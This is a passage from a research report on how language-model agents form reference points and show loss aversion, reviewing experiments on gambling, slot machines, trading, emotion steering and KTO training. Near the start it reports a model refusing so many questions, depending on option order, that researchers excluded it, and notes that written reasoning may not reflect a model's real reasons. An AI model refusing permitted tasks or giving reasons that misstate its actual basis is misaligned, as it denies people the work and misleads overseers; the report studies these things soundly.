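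Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 tasks. In one of them, an AI system chooses between two sets of rules for how many of its decisions it can make without human review. Opus 5 in one run chose a guaranteed 14 decisions in 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10. It explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors.

If that explanation is right, the choice doesn't show risk aversion. An agent that prefers more oversight would choose 14 over an average of 45 even if it were indifferent to risk. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the experimenter can call the choice risk aversion only by assuming that the agent wants more autonomy.

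Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused the autonomy question 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent of the time when the sure option did, so the refusals seem to depend more on how the options were presented than on the decision itself.

The pension scenario gives the clearest example of a model adding its own baseline. A fund manager chooses between a fund with a guaranteed annual return and one with an even chance of returning 12 or 2 per cent. In two runs where the guaranteed return was 5 per cent, Opus 5 mentioned that pension funds typically assume returns of about 7 per cent, a figure that was not in the prompt.

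With r at 7 and the usual human α and λ, the sure 5 per cent is worth −4.1 and the gamble −2.6, so the agent should gamble. One run gambled, saying that 5 per cent guaranteed a shortfall. The other took the 5 per cent, saying that a fund can plan for a predictable shortfall but might not recover from a decade at 2 per cent. Both explanations contained the same baseline, so the baseline alone didn't determine the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it made a choice.

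### Stated thresholds and unstated meanings

The benchmark's most relevant result concerns the consequences of a bad outcome. In some scenarios, the low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. In others, it was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and the model had to decide how much that mattered.

Mikaelson and colleagues compared three scenarios whose prompts stated a consequence with three whose prompts didn't. Before any rewording, the models were about equally far from expected value in all six. Rewording the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between the best and worst outcomes when the prompt stated a consequence, and by 0.15 to 0.24 when it didn't. For a gamble between 0 and 100 trips, that would be 1 to 6 trips with a stated consequence and 15 to 24 without one.

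A movable reference point could produce shifts of this size. Suppose an agent has the usual human α and λ and faces an even chance of 0 or 100 trips. If it measures from 50 trips, its certainty equivalent is 38.3 trips. If new wording makes it measure from 100, its certainty equivalent rises to 54.5 trips, a shift of 0.16 of the range. A stated consequence might prevent this by fixing the point at which results become bad.

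The researchers instead think the model is unsure which norm applies, so it decides separately in each run whether to maximise the quantity or hold back for some unstated reason, such as safety. On this view, "the bridge closes" removes the uncertainty because it makes keeping the bridge open the obvious rule.

One detail favours their account. In some scenarios, including the farming one, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity. That sentence tells the model which norm to follow without giving it a baseline. But it could also have prompted the model to calculate expected values, which would hide the effect of any reference point it had been using.

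The stable choices aren't evidence of a reference point either. Closing a bridge has real downsides, and an agent that cared only about final outcomes would also give up some expected value to avoid them.

A better test would add a baseline without adding a norm. In the farming scenario, one crop yields 4 tonnes per hectare for certain and the other has an even chance of 7 tonnes or 1. Different versions of the prompt could give last year's harvest as 1, 4 or 7 tonnes per hectare. For an agent that measured from last year's harvest, with the usual human α and λ, the risky crop would have a certainty equivalent of 3.7 tonnes if that harvest was 1, 3.3 if it was 4 and 4.3 if it was 7. Uncertainty about norms gives no reason to expect that pattern, especially the switch to seeking risk when the harvest was 7.

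Researchers would also need to add losses to the benchmark. Its closest scenario is a subway that will take 3 or 12 years to build, where a higher number is worse. But the scenario gives no planned opening date to measure a delay against.

### Stating the baseline in a specification

The shop's owner could set the baseline in the instructions, for example by saying that all revenue counts as money earned and that last month's figure is only for information. If the owner has a target, they could add that a dollar below it matters no more than a dollar above it. They could also limit the acceptable loss, for example by ruling out any promotion that might lose more than $1,000.

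A limit on the month's total needs more care. If the instructions say that revenue must not finish below $115,000 and revenue is heading for $114,000, the agent may gamble to get above the limit, like the agent in the earlier example whose reward depended on passing $100,000. The owner should therefore say what to do if revenue is on course to finish below the limit.

Stating a baseline doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Suppose revenue is $117,000 on the last day of the month, and the agent can leave it there or run one of two promotions. Promotion A has an even chance of adding $3,000 or losing $3,200. Promotion B has an even chance of adding $3,400 or losing $3,000. If the agent has the α and λ typical of humans, its choices depend on its reference point.

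| Reference point | Promotion A | Promotion B |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's revenue ($120,000) | run | run |
| Revenue so far ($117,000) | refuse | refuse |
| Zero | refuse | run |

An agent that maximises expected revenue makes the same choices as one that measures from zero, which is probably what the owner wants.

The researcher would offer both promotions under several sets of instructions that differ only in the baseline they state. Another set should replace the baseline with an irrelevant sentence, because almost any added text might affect a model as sensitive as Opus 5. Mikaelson and colleagues used "It is a Tuesday". A request to maximise revenue could change the choices by itself, so it should appear in every set or in none. The researcher should also reword the instructions, and should repeat the test with larger sums because several models became more cautious as the stakes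 rose.

If the agent's choices match the same row of the table whatever baseline the instructions state, the stated baseline isn't changing its behaviour. An owner who wants different behaviour would need a control outside the instructions, such as software that blocks any promotion above a set cost.

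## Reference points formed from feedback during a task

An agent can also form a reference point from its own results, even if its instructions never mention one. Suppose an agent tries two promotions in a small shop, which bring in $150 and $180 a day, and two in a large shop, which bring in $210 and $240. If it remembers only how each promotion did against the other one in the same shop, it records the $180 promotion as a success and the $210 one as a failure. Each promotion then has a local reference point, which is the result of the other promotion in that shop.

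Learning only relative values does no harm while the agent chooses within one shop, but it can be detected by making the agent choose across shops. An agent that learned the amounts prefers the $210 promotion, while one that learned only relative values prefers the $180 promotion. The test detects only baselines that differ between options, because an agent that measured all four promotions from $200 would still rank them correctly.

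### Slot machines learned in pairs

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, ran this test with eight imaginary slot machines. The machines came in four pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. A model was given each pair five times and saw what both machines paid. It then chose one machine from every possible pair, once each and without feedback. Each model went through the task 30 times.

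Of the four models tested, only GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B learned the original pairs well enough for further analysis. The table shows how often these two models picked the higher-paying machine when choosing between the $18 machine, which had been the better of its pair, and a machine that paid more but had been the worse of its own pair.

| Model and prompt | $21 over $18 | $27 over $18 | $33 over $18 |
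|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, standard | 17% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, payouts compared | 3% | 31% | 63% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, estimates first | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, standard | 50% | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B, payouts compared | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B, estimates first | 80% | 100% | 97% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 Turbo usually gave up $3 to get the machine that had won its pair, but it rarely gave up $15. Its choices therefore reflected both the amounts and the rankings within pairs. When the prompt stated the comparison in each round ("4 dollars more than"), both models relied much more on the rankings, and Llama 2 70B usually preferred the $18 machine even to the $33 one.

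Every prompt contained all the past payouts, so the models didn't need to remember anything. When Hayes and colleagues told them to estimate each machine's payout before choosing, the bias almost disappeared. Listing each payout on its own line, which made the pairs less obvious, removed most of the bias for GPT-4 Turbo but made little difference for Llama 2 70B. Habit can't explain the bias, since the prompts didn't record which machines the model had chosen earlier.

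*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) extended the same team's work to five tasks and four models. Spelling out the comparisons in the prompt raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 per cent but lowered it on the new combinations from 77 to 73 per cent. The models favoured local winners more than a payoff-maximising agent would in two of the five tasks with the standard prompt, and in four with the comparisons.

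To describe these choices, Hayes and colleagues fitted learning models in which the value of a payout has two parts:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

Absolute value is the payout's position, from 0 to 1, in the range of all payouts so far. Relative value is its position in the current round's range, so the better of two machines gets 1 and the worse gets 0. The weight ω averaged 0.13 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with comparisons.

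Payouts in the eight-machine task ran from about $12 to $39. With that range, an ω of 0.13 makes winning the pair worth about $4, and an ω of 0.26 makes it worth nearly $10. This roughly matches GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour in the first study, although the two values of ω are averages across all the tasks and models.

The team also tested Gemma 7B, a base model without post-training, on the eight-machine task. It picked the local winner 91 per cent of the time when the prompt included comparisons and 61 per cent with the standard prompt. A payoff-maximising agent would pick it 62.5 per cent of the time, so the results support the team's description of the bias as robust only when comparisons are included.

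All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results should be read as evidence about older models. The prompts also told the models not to explain their choices. A current reasoning model may well average each machine's payouts before it answers, roughly as the older models did when told to estimate payouts. A replication should therefore test models with and without reasoning, and use histories long enough to make averaging laborious.

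Neither study measured how the models treat risk around the local baseline. In the eight-machine task, each machine paid nearly the same amount every time, so there was little risk to avoid or seek.

### When the current estimate is the baseline

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for training agents by trial and error, uses the agent's current estimate as a reference point that separates good surprises from bad ones. Like the ordinary Q-learner described earlier, the agent updates this estimate by adding each prediction error multiplied by the learning rate.

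This is an expectation-based reference rule, whereas the local baseline in the slot-machine studies was the neighbour's payout. With a single learning rate, the rule doesn't distort what the agent learns. The agent's estimates for the $18 and $21 machines settle near those amounts, so it passes the cross-pair test.

Unequal learning rates change this. Suppose the agent uses a rate of k₊ after good surprises and k₋ after bad ones, and repeatedly plays a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Its estimate, V, stops drifting when the average upward step equals the average downward step:

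k₊ × (100 − V) = k₋ × V, so V = 100 × k₊ / (k₊ + k₋)

If k₊ and k₋ are equal, V settles around $50. If k₋ is 2.25 times k₊, V settles around $30.80, the value that Ratliff and Mazumdar's Q-learner reaches with λ = 2.25. If k₊ is 2.25 times k₋, V settles around $69.20. In all three cases, the agent's estimate for a sure $50 stays at $50 once learned, because there are no more surprises. An agent that learns faster from bad surprises will therefore choose the sure $50 over the flip, even though its reward function doesn't penalise risk.

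Hayes and colleagues did find unequal rates, but the difference depended on whether a surprise confirmed the agent's choice. With the standard prompt, their best description of the language models used a rate of 0.48 for surprises that confirmed a choice and 0.17 for surprises that counted against it. A good result from the chosen machine confirms the choice, and so does a bad result from the rejected one. With these rates, an agent that always chose the $100 flip would come to value it at about $74, while one that always rejected the flip but saw the results would value it at about $26. The agent's apparent attitude to risk would then depend on its past choices. The rates also only summarise choices, because a language model doesn't store an estimate between rounds but rereads the whole history each time.

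### Reversal points

If a system contains a unit that signals prediction errors, a researcher can look for its baseline directly by varying the reward and finding the amount at which the unit's response changes from negative to positive. This amount is called the unit's reversal point.

In 2020, Dabney and colleagues estimated reversal points for dopamine neurons in mice that received rewards of several unpredictable sizes. A neuron fired faster than its resting rate when a reward was above its reversal point and slower when the reward was below it. Reversal points differed between neurons, and neurons with higher reversal points tended to respond more strongly to rewards above the point than to rewards below it.

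Unequal learning rates predict this pattern. Three units that learn about the $100 flip with ratios of k₊ to k₋ of 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1 settle on estimates of around $25, $50 and $75, so an unexpected $40 is a good surprise for the first unit and a bad one for the other two. Dabney and colleagues concluded that the cells together encode the spread of possible rewards as well as the average. Such a system has many reference points, and its attitude to risk depends on how it combines them when it chooses.

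The method is harder to apply to a language model because nobody knows in advance which units, if any, signal prediction errors. An artificial unit also has no resting rate, so the researcher has to choose which activity level counts as zero. The position of the reversal point depends on that choice, so a shift in the reversal point would be more informative. For example, a researcher could vary one slot machine's payout while its neighbour pays $15, then repeat this with a neighbour that pays $24. If the payout at which a unit's activity crosses a fixed level rises by about $9, the unit's activity reflects the difference between the two payouts.

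Hayes and colleagues also examined the internal activations of Gemma 7B. With the standard prompt, 3 per cent of the units in its final hidden layer tracked the difference in relative value between the two machines, and 19 per cent tracked the difference in absolute value. With comparisons in the prompt, these shares were 72 and 2 per cent. The model's internal state therefore contained information about the local baseline, but these correlations don't locate a reversal point or show that the units affected the choice.

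### Chasing losses

During a longer task, an agent builds up a history of its own wins and losses. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six small or older models $100 to play a slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, so each bet lost 10 per cent on average. A model could stop at any time. In half the games the stake was fixed at $10, and in the other half the model chose it each round.

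With fixed stakes, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1 per cent of its 1,600 games. When the models chose their stakes, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5 per cent for Gemma 2 9B to 72 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing by how much the stake grew, as a share of the balance, after a loss. This share grew by an average of 58 per cent when models chose the stake and 10 per cent when the stake was fixed. They acknowledge that part of this growth comes from the balance shrinking after a loss. A model that bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets $30 again has raised its stake from 30 to 43 per cent of its balance without betting more money. The share also grew by 28 per cent after a win, when repeating the same bet would have lowered it, so the models were also betting more after wins, which loss chasing can't explain.

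A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence. When the stake was fixed at $70, the model bet again after its first loss in 18 per cent of games and went bankrupt in 2 per cent. When it chose one stake of up to $70 and had to keep it, it bet again after its first loss in 45 per cent of games and went bankrupt in 5 per cent. When it could choose a new stake each round, it always bet again after its first loss and went bankrupt in 85 per cent of games. Its average stake was lowest in this last condition, so the bankruptcies came mainly from continuing to bet.

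Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to reset their reference point after a loss and use the new one to justify larger bets. But chasing, as this report uses the term, requires the reference point r to stay where it was before the loss, because an agent that moved r down to its current balance would have no loss left to recover. The racetrack bettor keeps betting because r stays at its level at the start of the day. The slot-machine prompt also repeated "Initial funds: $100" in every round, so the models didn't have to form that baseline from feedback alone.

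A fixed r at $100 can explain why the models chased losses but not why they started to play. An agent with α = 0.8, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting refuses every bet when it has $100. Once it is down to $55, stopping has a value of −47.3 and a $23 bet, which would take it to $101 if it won, has a value of −45.8, so it bets. With α at 0.88, the two values are almost equal. But when the models could choose their stakes, they placed at least one bet in 82 to 99.9 per cent of games. They may have misjudged the odds, or assumed that someone at a slot machine is supposed to play.

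Some of the study's prompts stated both the payout and the chance of winning. In the four models analysed, these prompts lowered the bankruptcy rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points compared with prompts that had the same number of added instructions. Not knowing the payout and the odds therefore explains little of the behaviour.

In the other check, the models were told that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When models chose their stakes, this reduced the bankruptcy rate from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15 to 0 for Gemma 2 9B and from 82 to 47 for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two models' bankruptcies without this information seem better explained by a failure to work out or act on the expected loss than by a reference point, although the models may just have been following advice. A reference point is a more plausible explanation for Llama's remaining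 47 per cent, but a small model may also ignore advice for other reasons.

The models' written reasoning instead fits a baseline at the starting balance. In five of the six models, phrases about recovering losses were more common when the model chose its stakes, while phrases about changed odds became more common in some models and less common in others. However, the stated reasons may not have caused the bets.

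A cleaner experiment would vary the shortfall and the losing streak separately. In one version, the agent has $55 left from $100 and sees no earlier rounds. In another, it has just lost four times, but the experimenter has restored its balance to $100. An agent whose reference point r is $100 should take more risk in the first version, while one that overestimates its chance of winning after a losing streak should take more risk in the second.

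### Falling short of a target

Lee and colleagues also gave the models an investment game that stated all the odds. In the version that the two open models played, a model could stop in each round or choose one of three gambles: a 50 per cent chance of 1.8 times the investment, a 25 per cent chance of 3.6 times, or a 10 per cent chance of 9 times. All three lose 10 per cent on average, so they differ only in risk. Half the prompts told the model to set itself a target and base its decisions on it.

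The table shows how an agent with $100 would value a $10 investment if its reference point r were its current balance or a target of $200. The agent has the α and λ typical of humans and weights outcomes by their stated probabilities.

| Option | r = $100 | r = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −129.5 |
| 50% chance of $18 | −5.4 | −130.6 |
| 25% chance of $36 | −8.4 | −130.4 |
| 10% chance of $90 | −10.6 | −129.9 |

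Raising r to the target reverses the ranking of the gambles, so the long shot goes from worst to best. Stopping is still slightly better than any of them.

The models moved in the same direction. The goal instruction raised the long shot's share of choices from 26–32 per cent to 38–42 per cent and the bankruptcy rate from 19 to 36 per cent. The increase in bankruptcy came almost entirely from the four closed models, and the rate hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. An instruction to maximise the reward didn't raise bankruptcy on its own. The long shot's exact shares are unreliable for the two GPT models because many of their replies were cut off. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose replies were complete, the goal instruction on its own raised the long shot's share from 32 to 39 per cent.

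Misjudged odds are a weaker explanation here than in the slot-machine game, because the prompt gave the odds and the goal instruction didn't change them. But the models may have been following that instruction. An agent that cared only about its chance of reaching $200 would also favour long shots, even with no loss aversion and a linear value function. The same choices could therefore come from a goal or from a bias, which is again Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

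The models also raised their targets during play in 25 to 37 per cent of games with the goal instruction, counting only targets they stated outright. An agent that used its target as r and kept raising it would stay in the region of losses, where it seeks risk, even while it was winning. A researcher could check for this by comparing a model's choices just before and just after it raises its target.

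One experiment with six models is limited evidence about how targets affect models. Payne's story about a losing championship team also involves a shortfall, but no option could make up the 15 points, so the story doesn't show how models act when a target is within reach.

### Purchase prices in trading

Investors tend to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep shares that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. A reference point at the purchase price could produce this effect, because investors would avoid risk by selling when they are ahead and seek risk by holding on when they are behind.

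Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, looked for the effect in simulated markets with agents built on 14 language models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares and traded for 20 rounds. It could see its past trades, and wrote notes to itself and forecast prices before placing orders. After adjustment for differences between agents, rounds and simulations, an agent was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the latest price was above its average purchase price.

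A belief that high prices will soon fall could also cause this. When Ouyang and Sui accounted for the agents' own forecasts, the difference shrank only to 3.3 points, so expected price falls seem to explain little of it.

But the design doesn't separate the effect of a gain from the effect of an overpriced share. Cash earned 5 per cent a round and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7, so a share was worth 14. The researchers also used 14 as the purchase price of the shares that agents received at the start. For an agent that hadn't bought any more, a price of 16 meant both a gain and a dividend yield of only 4.4 per cent, less than it could earn on cash. It had a good reason to sell even if it expected the price to stay at 16 and ignored what the shares had cost. Comparing agents in the same market and round that had bought at different prices would largely remove this problem. Without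 that comparison, the result is only weak evidence for a reference point.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether agents kept the same trading style after losses. It compared 16 strongly loss-averse agents with 16 weakly loss-averse ones. All four models behaved broadly as loss aversion predicts, though DeepSeek did so least consistently. The study used the break-even point as a key baseline, so its results are better evidence of how agents respond to that baseline than of whether they use a different one.

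An agent might instead use the highest past price as its reference point. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto et al., 2025) gives the example of an investor who buys a share at $300, after which the price rises to $400 and then falls to $350. The share is now worth $50 more than the investor paid but $50 less than at its peak. A researcher could show an agent two price histories with these purchase and current prices, but with peaks of $360 and $400. An agent that measures from the purchase price should be equally willing to sell in both, if its forecasts are the same. An agent that measures from the peak would count a loss of $10 in one history and $50 in the other.

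## What changes a model's attitude to losses

The two price histories differ only in their peaks, so if an agent sells in one and holds in the other, the peak must be the cause. Comparisons between models don't isolate a single cause in this way. Marks and Vollberg estimated different values of λ for GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick, but the models also differ in size, training text and post-training, and any of these could be responsible.

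An intervention keeps the questions the same and changes one thing, such as a paragraph in the prompt or a step of training, so if λ changes, the intervention caused it. The experiment also tests whether λ is a stable trait. If a model's λ rises from 1.1 to 1.8 after it reads an abstract, neither value is much of a guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

### Reading about other people's choices

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, described an invented experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. Participants could accept or refuse six coin tosses, each offering a $6 win or a loss of between $2 and $7. In one version, participants were loss-averse, and 75 per cent refused the toss with a $6 loss. In the other, they were gain-seeking, and 65 per cent accepted that toss. The models then faced the six tosses themselves, in 100 runs for each version and sample size.

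| Model | People in the experiment | λ, loss-averse version | λ, gain-seeking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,583 | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10,583 | 1.74 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43 | 1.74 | 0.93 |

Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated λ for each run as the average of two ratios: $6 divided by the largest loss the model accepted, and $6 divided by the smallest loss it refused. A run that accepts a $3 loss and refuses a $4 loss scores 1.75, and one that accepts $6 and refuses $7 scores 0.93. In the loss-averse version, people split evenly at $3 and most refused $4. In the gain-seeking version, most accepted $6 and refused $7. So Qwen seems to have followed the majority almost exactly. GPT-4o shifted less, and its figures are consistent with between half and two-thirds of its runs refusing to risk $5 after reading about loss-averse people.

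The number of people made no significant difference, which Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret as shallow copying that ignores statistics. That seems too strong, because if 75 per cent of 43 people refuse a toss, the standard error is under 7 percentage points, and a careful reader would also conclude that most people refuse it. A sample of four would have been a harder test of whether the model ignores sample size.

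A different experiment in the same paper is better evidence of copying without understanding. The models read that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This doesn't show that people like Tenits, since 28 Tenits are worth more than 26 Tanas. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when people had chosen fewer Tenits over more Tanas. In its written answers, GPT-4o inferred a preference for the currency in every run.

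### Reading the research on loss aversion

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts from the three meta-analyses of human loss aversion described earlier. The models then answered questions about nine coin tosses, with losses of up to $10.

GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 when it read no abstract, 1.79 after it read one that reported a human λ of 1.96, and 1.04 after it read one that reported 1.07. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 after the abstract with the lowest reported λ to 1.17 after the one with the highest. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its λ was 1.08 after the paper with the lowest reported λ and 1.52 after the one with the highest.

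The score of 1.09 isn't evidence of loss aversion. An agent that maximises expected value and refuses ties would score 1.10 under this formula, because it would accept an even chance of winning $6 or losing $5 but refuse the bet if the possible loss were $6. The score of 1.79 shows a change in behaviour. It is roughly the score of an agent that refuses an even chance of winning $6 or losing $4, a bet worth $1 on average.

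Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the models copied loss aversion from papers that described it as a bias. But the prompt with the abstracts included an instruction to answer "using *only* the information provided below", which a model could reasonably interpret as a request to choose the way the paper describes people choosing. The instruction was the same for all three abstracts, so the differences between their results came from the abstracts' content. This doesn't show that the models would have copied the papers without being told to use them. The control prompt had neither the instruction nor an abstract, so comparing the other results with its 1.09 doesn't separate the effects of the two.

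The invented experiment is better evidence of spontaneous copying, because its prompt, as the paper describes it, contained no such instruction. But a model might still assume that someone who describes people's answers and then asks the same questions wants similar answers. A further version could test this by telling the model that the description was left over from another task.

In a follow-up, GPT-4o answered all the tosses together instead of one at a time. The description of other people then affected its choices only when the gain and loss were equal, in which case copying them doesn't change the average winnings. Both models are older. The prompts also named every win and loss, so these experiments don't show whether the reference point can move.

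### Fear in the prompt and in the activations

A researcher can also change what happens inside the model. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared two ways of making a model act as if it felt an emotion. One was a prompt that told the model to pretend to be, for example, afraid, usually with examples of fearful text. The other changed the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass forward as it processes text:

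new activation = old activation + s × v

Here v is a direction that distinguishes emotional text from neutral text, scaled to length 1, and s sets how strongly it is applied. Tak and colleagues found v by training a simple classifier on the activations from both kinds of text. In their main model, Qwen3-4B, they added it at two layers while the model reasoned and answered.

Without either intervention, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on closely followed expected value, with a λ of about 1. Tak and colleagues estimated λ from 50/50 gambles with possible gains and losses between $5 and $14. They fitted a line through the points where the model was equally likely to accept or refuse, and took its slope as λ.

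With fear in the prompt, the model refused every toss, including a chance to win $14 or lose $5, so there was no slope to fit and λ could not be estimated. With fear added to the activations, the model still responded to the amounts, but it required an extra gain before it would accept any loss, which Tak and colleagues call an entry fee.

An entry fee can be mistaken for a higher λ if an experimenter tests only one size of loss. Suppose an agent weighs gains and losses equally but wants an extra $2 to play any gamble. It needs a possible gain of $7 to risk $5 and $12 to risk $10, so the experimenter would estimate λ at 1.4 from the first bet or 1.2 from the second. Fear also made the model more cautious when every outcome was a gain, so the effect wasn't specific to losses.

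The two methods also produced different reasoning. With the prompt, the model reasoned about what a frightened person would do, so its choices may show only that it can play a role. Changing the activations made the reasoning itself sound frightened, and sometimes confused. In one example, Qwen3-8B lost track of whether the question asked for the better option or the worse one.

Fear reduced gambling and anger tended to increase it, so confusion can't explain all of the results, because it would push choices towards 50 per cent. But the effects varied between models. In Olmo-3-7B, the fear prompt mainly raised the entry fee. In several models without reasoning, larger losses made a toss more attractive according to the fitted line, which looks more like a failure to understand the task than an attitude to losses.

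### Selling prices below buying prices

People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Economists call this the endowment effect, and the usual explanation is loss aversion with the status quo as the reference point. If a mug is worth $6 to someone with λ = 2.25 and no curvature, giving it up counts as a loss of $13.50, so they would ask $13.50 to sell it but pay at most $6 to buy it.

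Tak and colleagues asked models to price mugs, notebooks, umbrellas and other small goods as both sellers and buyers. They told the seller that it had just received the item and asked for the lowest price it would accept. They told the buyer that it didn't own the item and asked for the most it would pay. Neither prompt mentioned an emotion or described anything as a loss.

Every model tested offered more as a buyer than it asked for as a seller, the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. Qwen3-4B asked for $5.17 on average but offered $7.89. If the model treated only the item as a possible loss, those prices would imply a λ of about 0.66. Its coin-toss choices gave a λ of about 1, so a single attitude to losses can't explain both results.

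One possible reason the selling price was lower than the buying price is that the seller's prompt sounded like an attempt to get rid of something. Tak and colleagues tested this with two new versions of the prompt. The average selling price was $3.84 when the prompt said the model wanted to get rid of the item, and $4.13 when it said the item was a gift that someone else had asked to buy. Both were still well below the buying price.

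Post-training for helpfulness may lead models to name a fair price rather than hold out for a high one, which could explain why they ask less for a mug than they offer to pay for one. Another possibility is that the models were estimating market prices, since a new mug costs more in a shop than its owner could easily resell it for. Replacing the mug with a token that the experimenter will exchange for exactly $6 would help test this, because the token has no separate resale price. A model that still asked for less than it offered would probably be following some rule about how sellers and buyers should behave. Either way, asking for less than they offer doesn't show that these models lack a reference point, because a habit of naming fair prices could hide one.

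### Alignment training and caution

Prompts and activations affect a model only while they are present, but training changes the model itself. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They trained one model on each quality and another on all three.

They then asked each model whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as an investor. The original model mostly chose risk-neutral, while the model trained on all three qualities chose risk-averse 98 per cent of the time. This model also invested less of an initial sum in a risky asset, and put less into shares when the alternative was government bonds. Telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse this.

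This is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model more cautious, but weak evidence about its attitude to losses. In the basic investment question, the model had $10 and could invest any part of it in an asset that was equally likely to double or become worthless. The expected return was zero, so a model might keep the $10 because it is loss-averse, because it dislikes any variation in outcomes, or because it breaks ties in favour of certainty.

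The training set was also small, with about 180 examples, a quarter of which Ouyang and colleagues held back for testing. The model may have learned to give safe-sounding answers in general. In another test, the models read company earnings calls and scored future investment. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the one trained on all three qualities, which Ouyang and colleagues interpret as excessive caution. A score near zero could also mean that the model gave nearly the same neutral answer to everything. Fine-tuning another copy on 180 answers about cooking would help show whether the ethical content mattered.

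Commercial post-training doesn't necessarily fix a model's attitude in this way. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Asking the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to be aggressive raised its score from 27 to 38, while asking the instruction-tuned version raised its score from 23 to 45. The instruction-tuned model had learned to do what users ask, which Ouyang and colleagues' few examples didn't teach.

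Training can also change whether a model has a consistent attitude. Wang, Li and Chen fitted many kinds of utility function to the models' choices between lotteries. The best one predicted 70 per cent of choices for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 94 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. A difference in fitted risk aversion between two such models could therefore reflect a difference in how noisy their choices are. Post-training does not explain every asymmetry between gains and losses, since the one base model that Marks and Vollberg tested also rated gains more strongly.

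### A reference point in the training objective

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a popular training method from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues' *KTO* (2024), has a reference point in its formula. It needs only single answers labelled good or bad, whereas earlier methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the method first measures how far training has changed the answer's probability:

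R = log(probability of y now / probability of y before training)

It then gives the answer a value:

v = λ_D × σ(β(R − z₀)) if the label is good

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − R)) if the label is bad

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the same curve as in the formula for choice probabilities, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the average of λ_D − v for good answers and λ_U − v for bad ones.

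The reference point is z₀, the average R of the answers the model would now give. Suppose β = 0.1, λ_D = 1, and training has made a good answer e² (about 7.4) times as probable, so R = 2. If z₀ is 0, the answer's value is 0.55. If training has also raised the average R to 2, the value is only 0.50. Training therefore increases a good answer's value only if it raises that answer's R by more than it raises z₀. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, and uses 0 if the estimate is negative.

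The curve flattens out on both sides of z₀, like a prospect-theory value function. But λ_D and λ_U, the weights on good and bad answers, are both 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion. The weights also depend on an answer's label, not on which side of z₀ it falls. If there are ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D between 10 and 15 and λ_U at 1, so that good answers in total get at least as much weight as bad ones. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a different training method, also describes the two weights as a way to handle unbalanced data.

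The reference point, z₀, affects how well the training works. Removing it lowered one model's score from 53.5 to 49.5 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 52.6 to 49.0 per cent on difficult reasoning tasks. But these tests measure ability and don't involve choices between gambles. *MR-Align* (2025) later used the method to train reasoning models to be more factual.

A model trained on an objective that contains a reference point won't necessarily make choices that depend on one. In KTO, the reference point z₀ is a baseline for changes in the probability of text, whereas the shop agent's r would be an amount of revenue. If people labelled answers as good whenever they maximised expected revenue, KTO would train the agent to maximise expected revenue, and its choices wouldn't depend on a reference point. Conversely, ordinary next-word training has no reference point in its formula,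 but training on the racetrack bettor's choices could teach a model to measure gains and losses from the start of the day.

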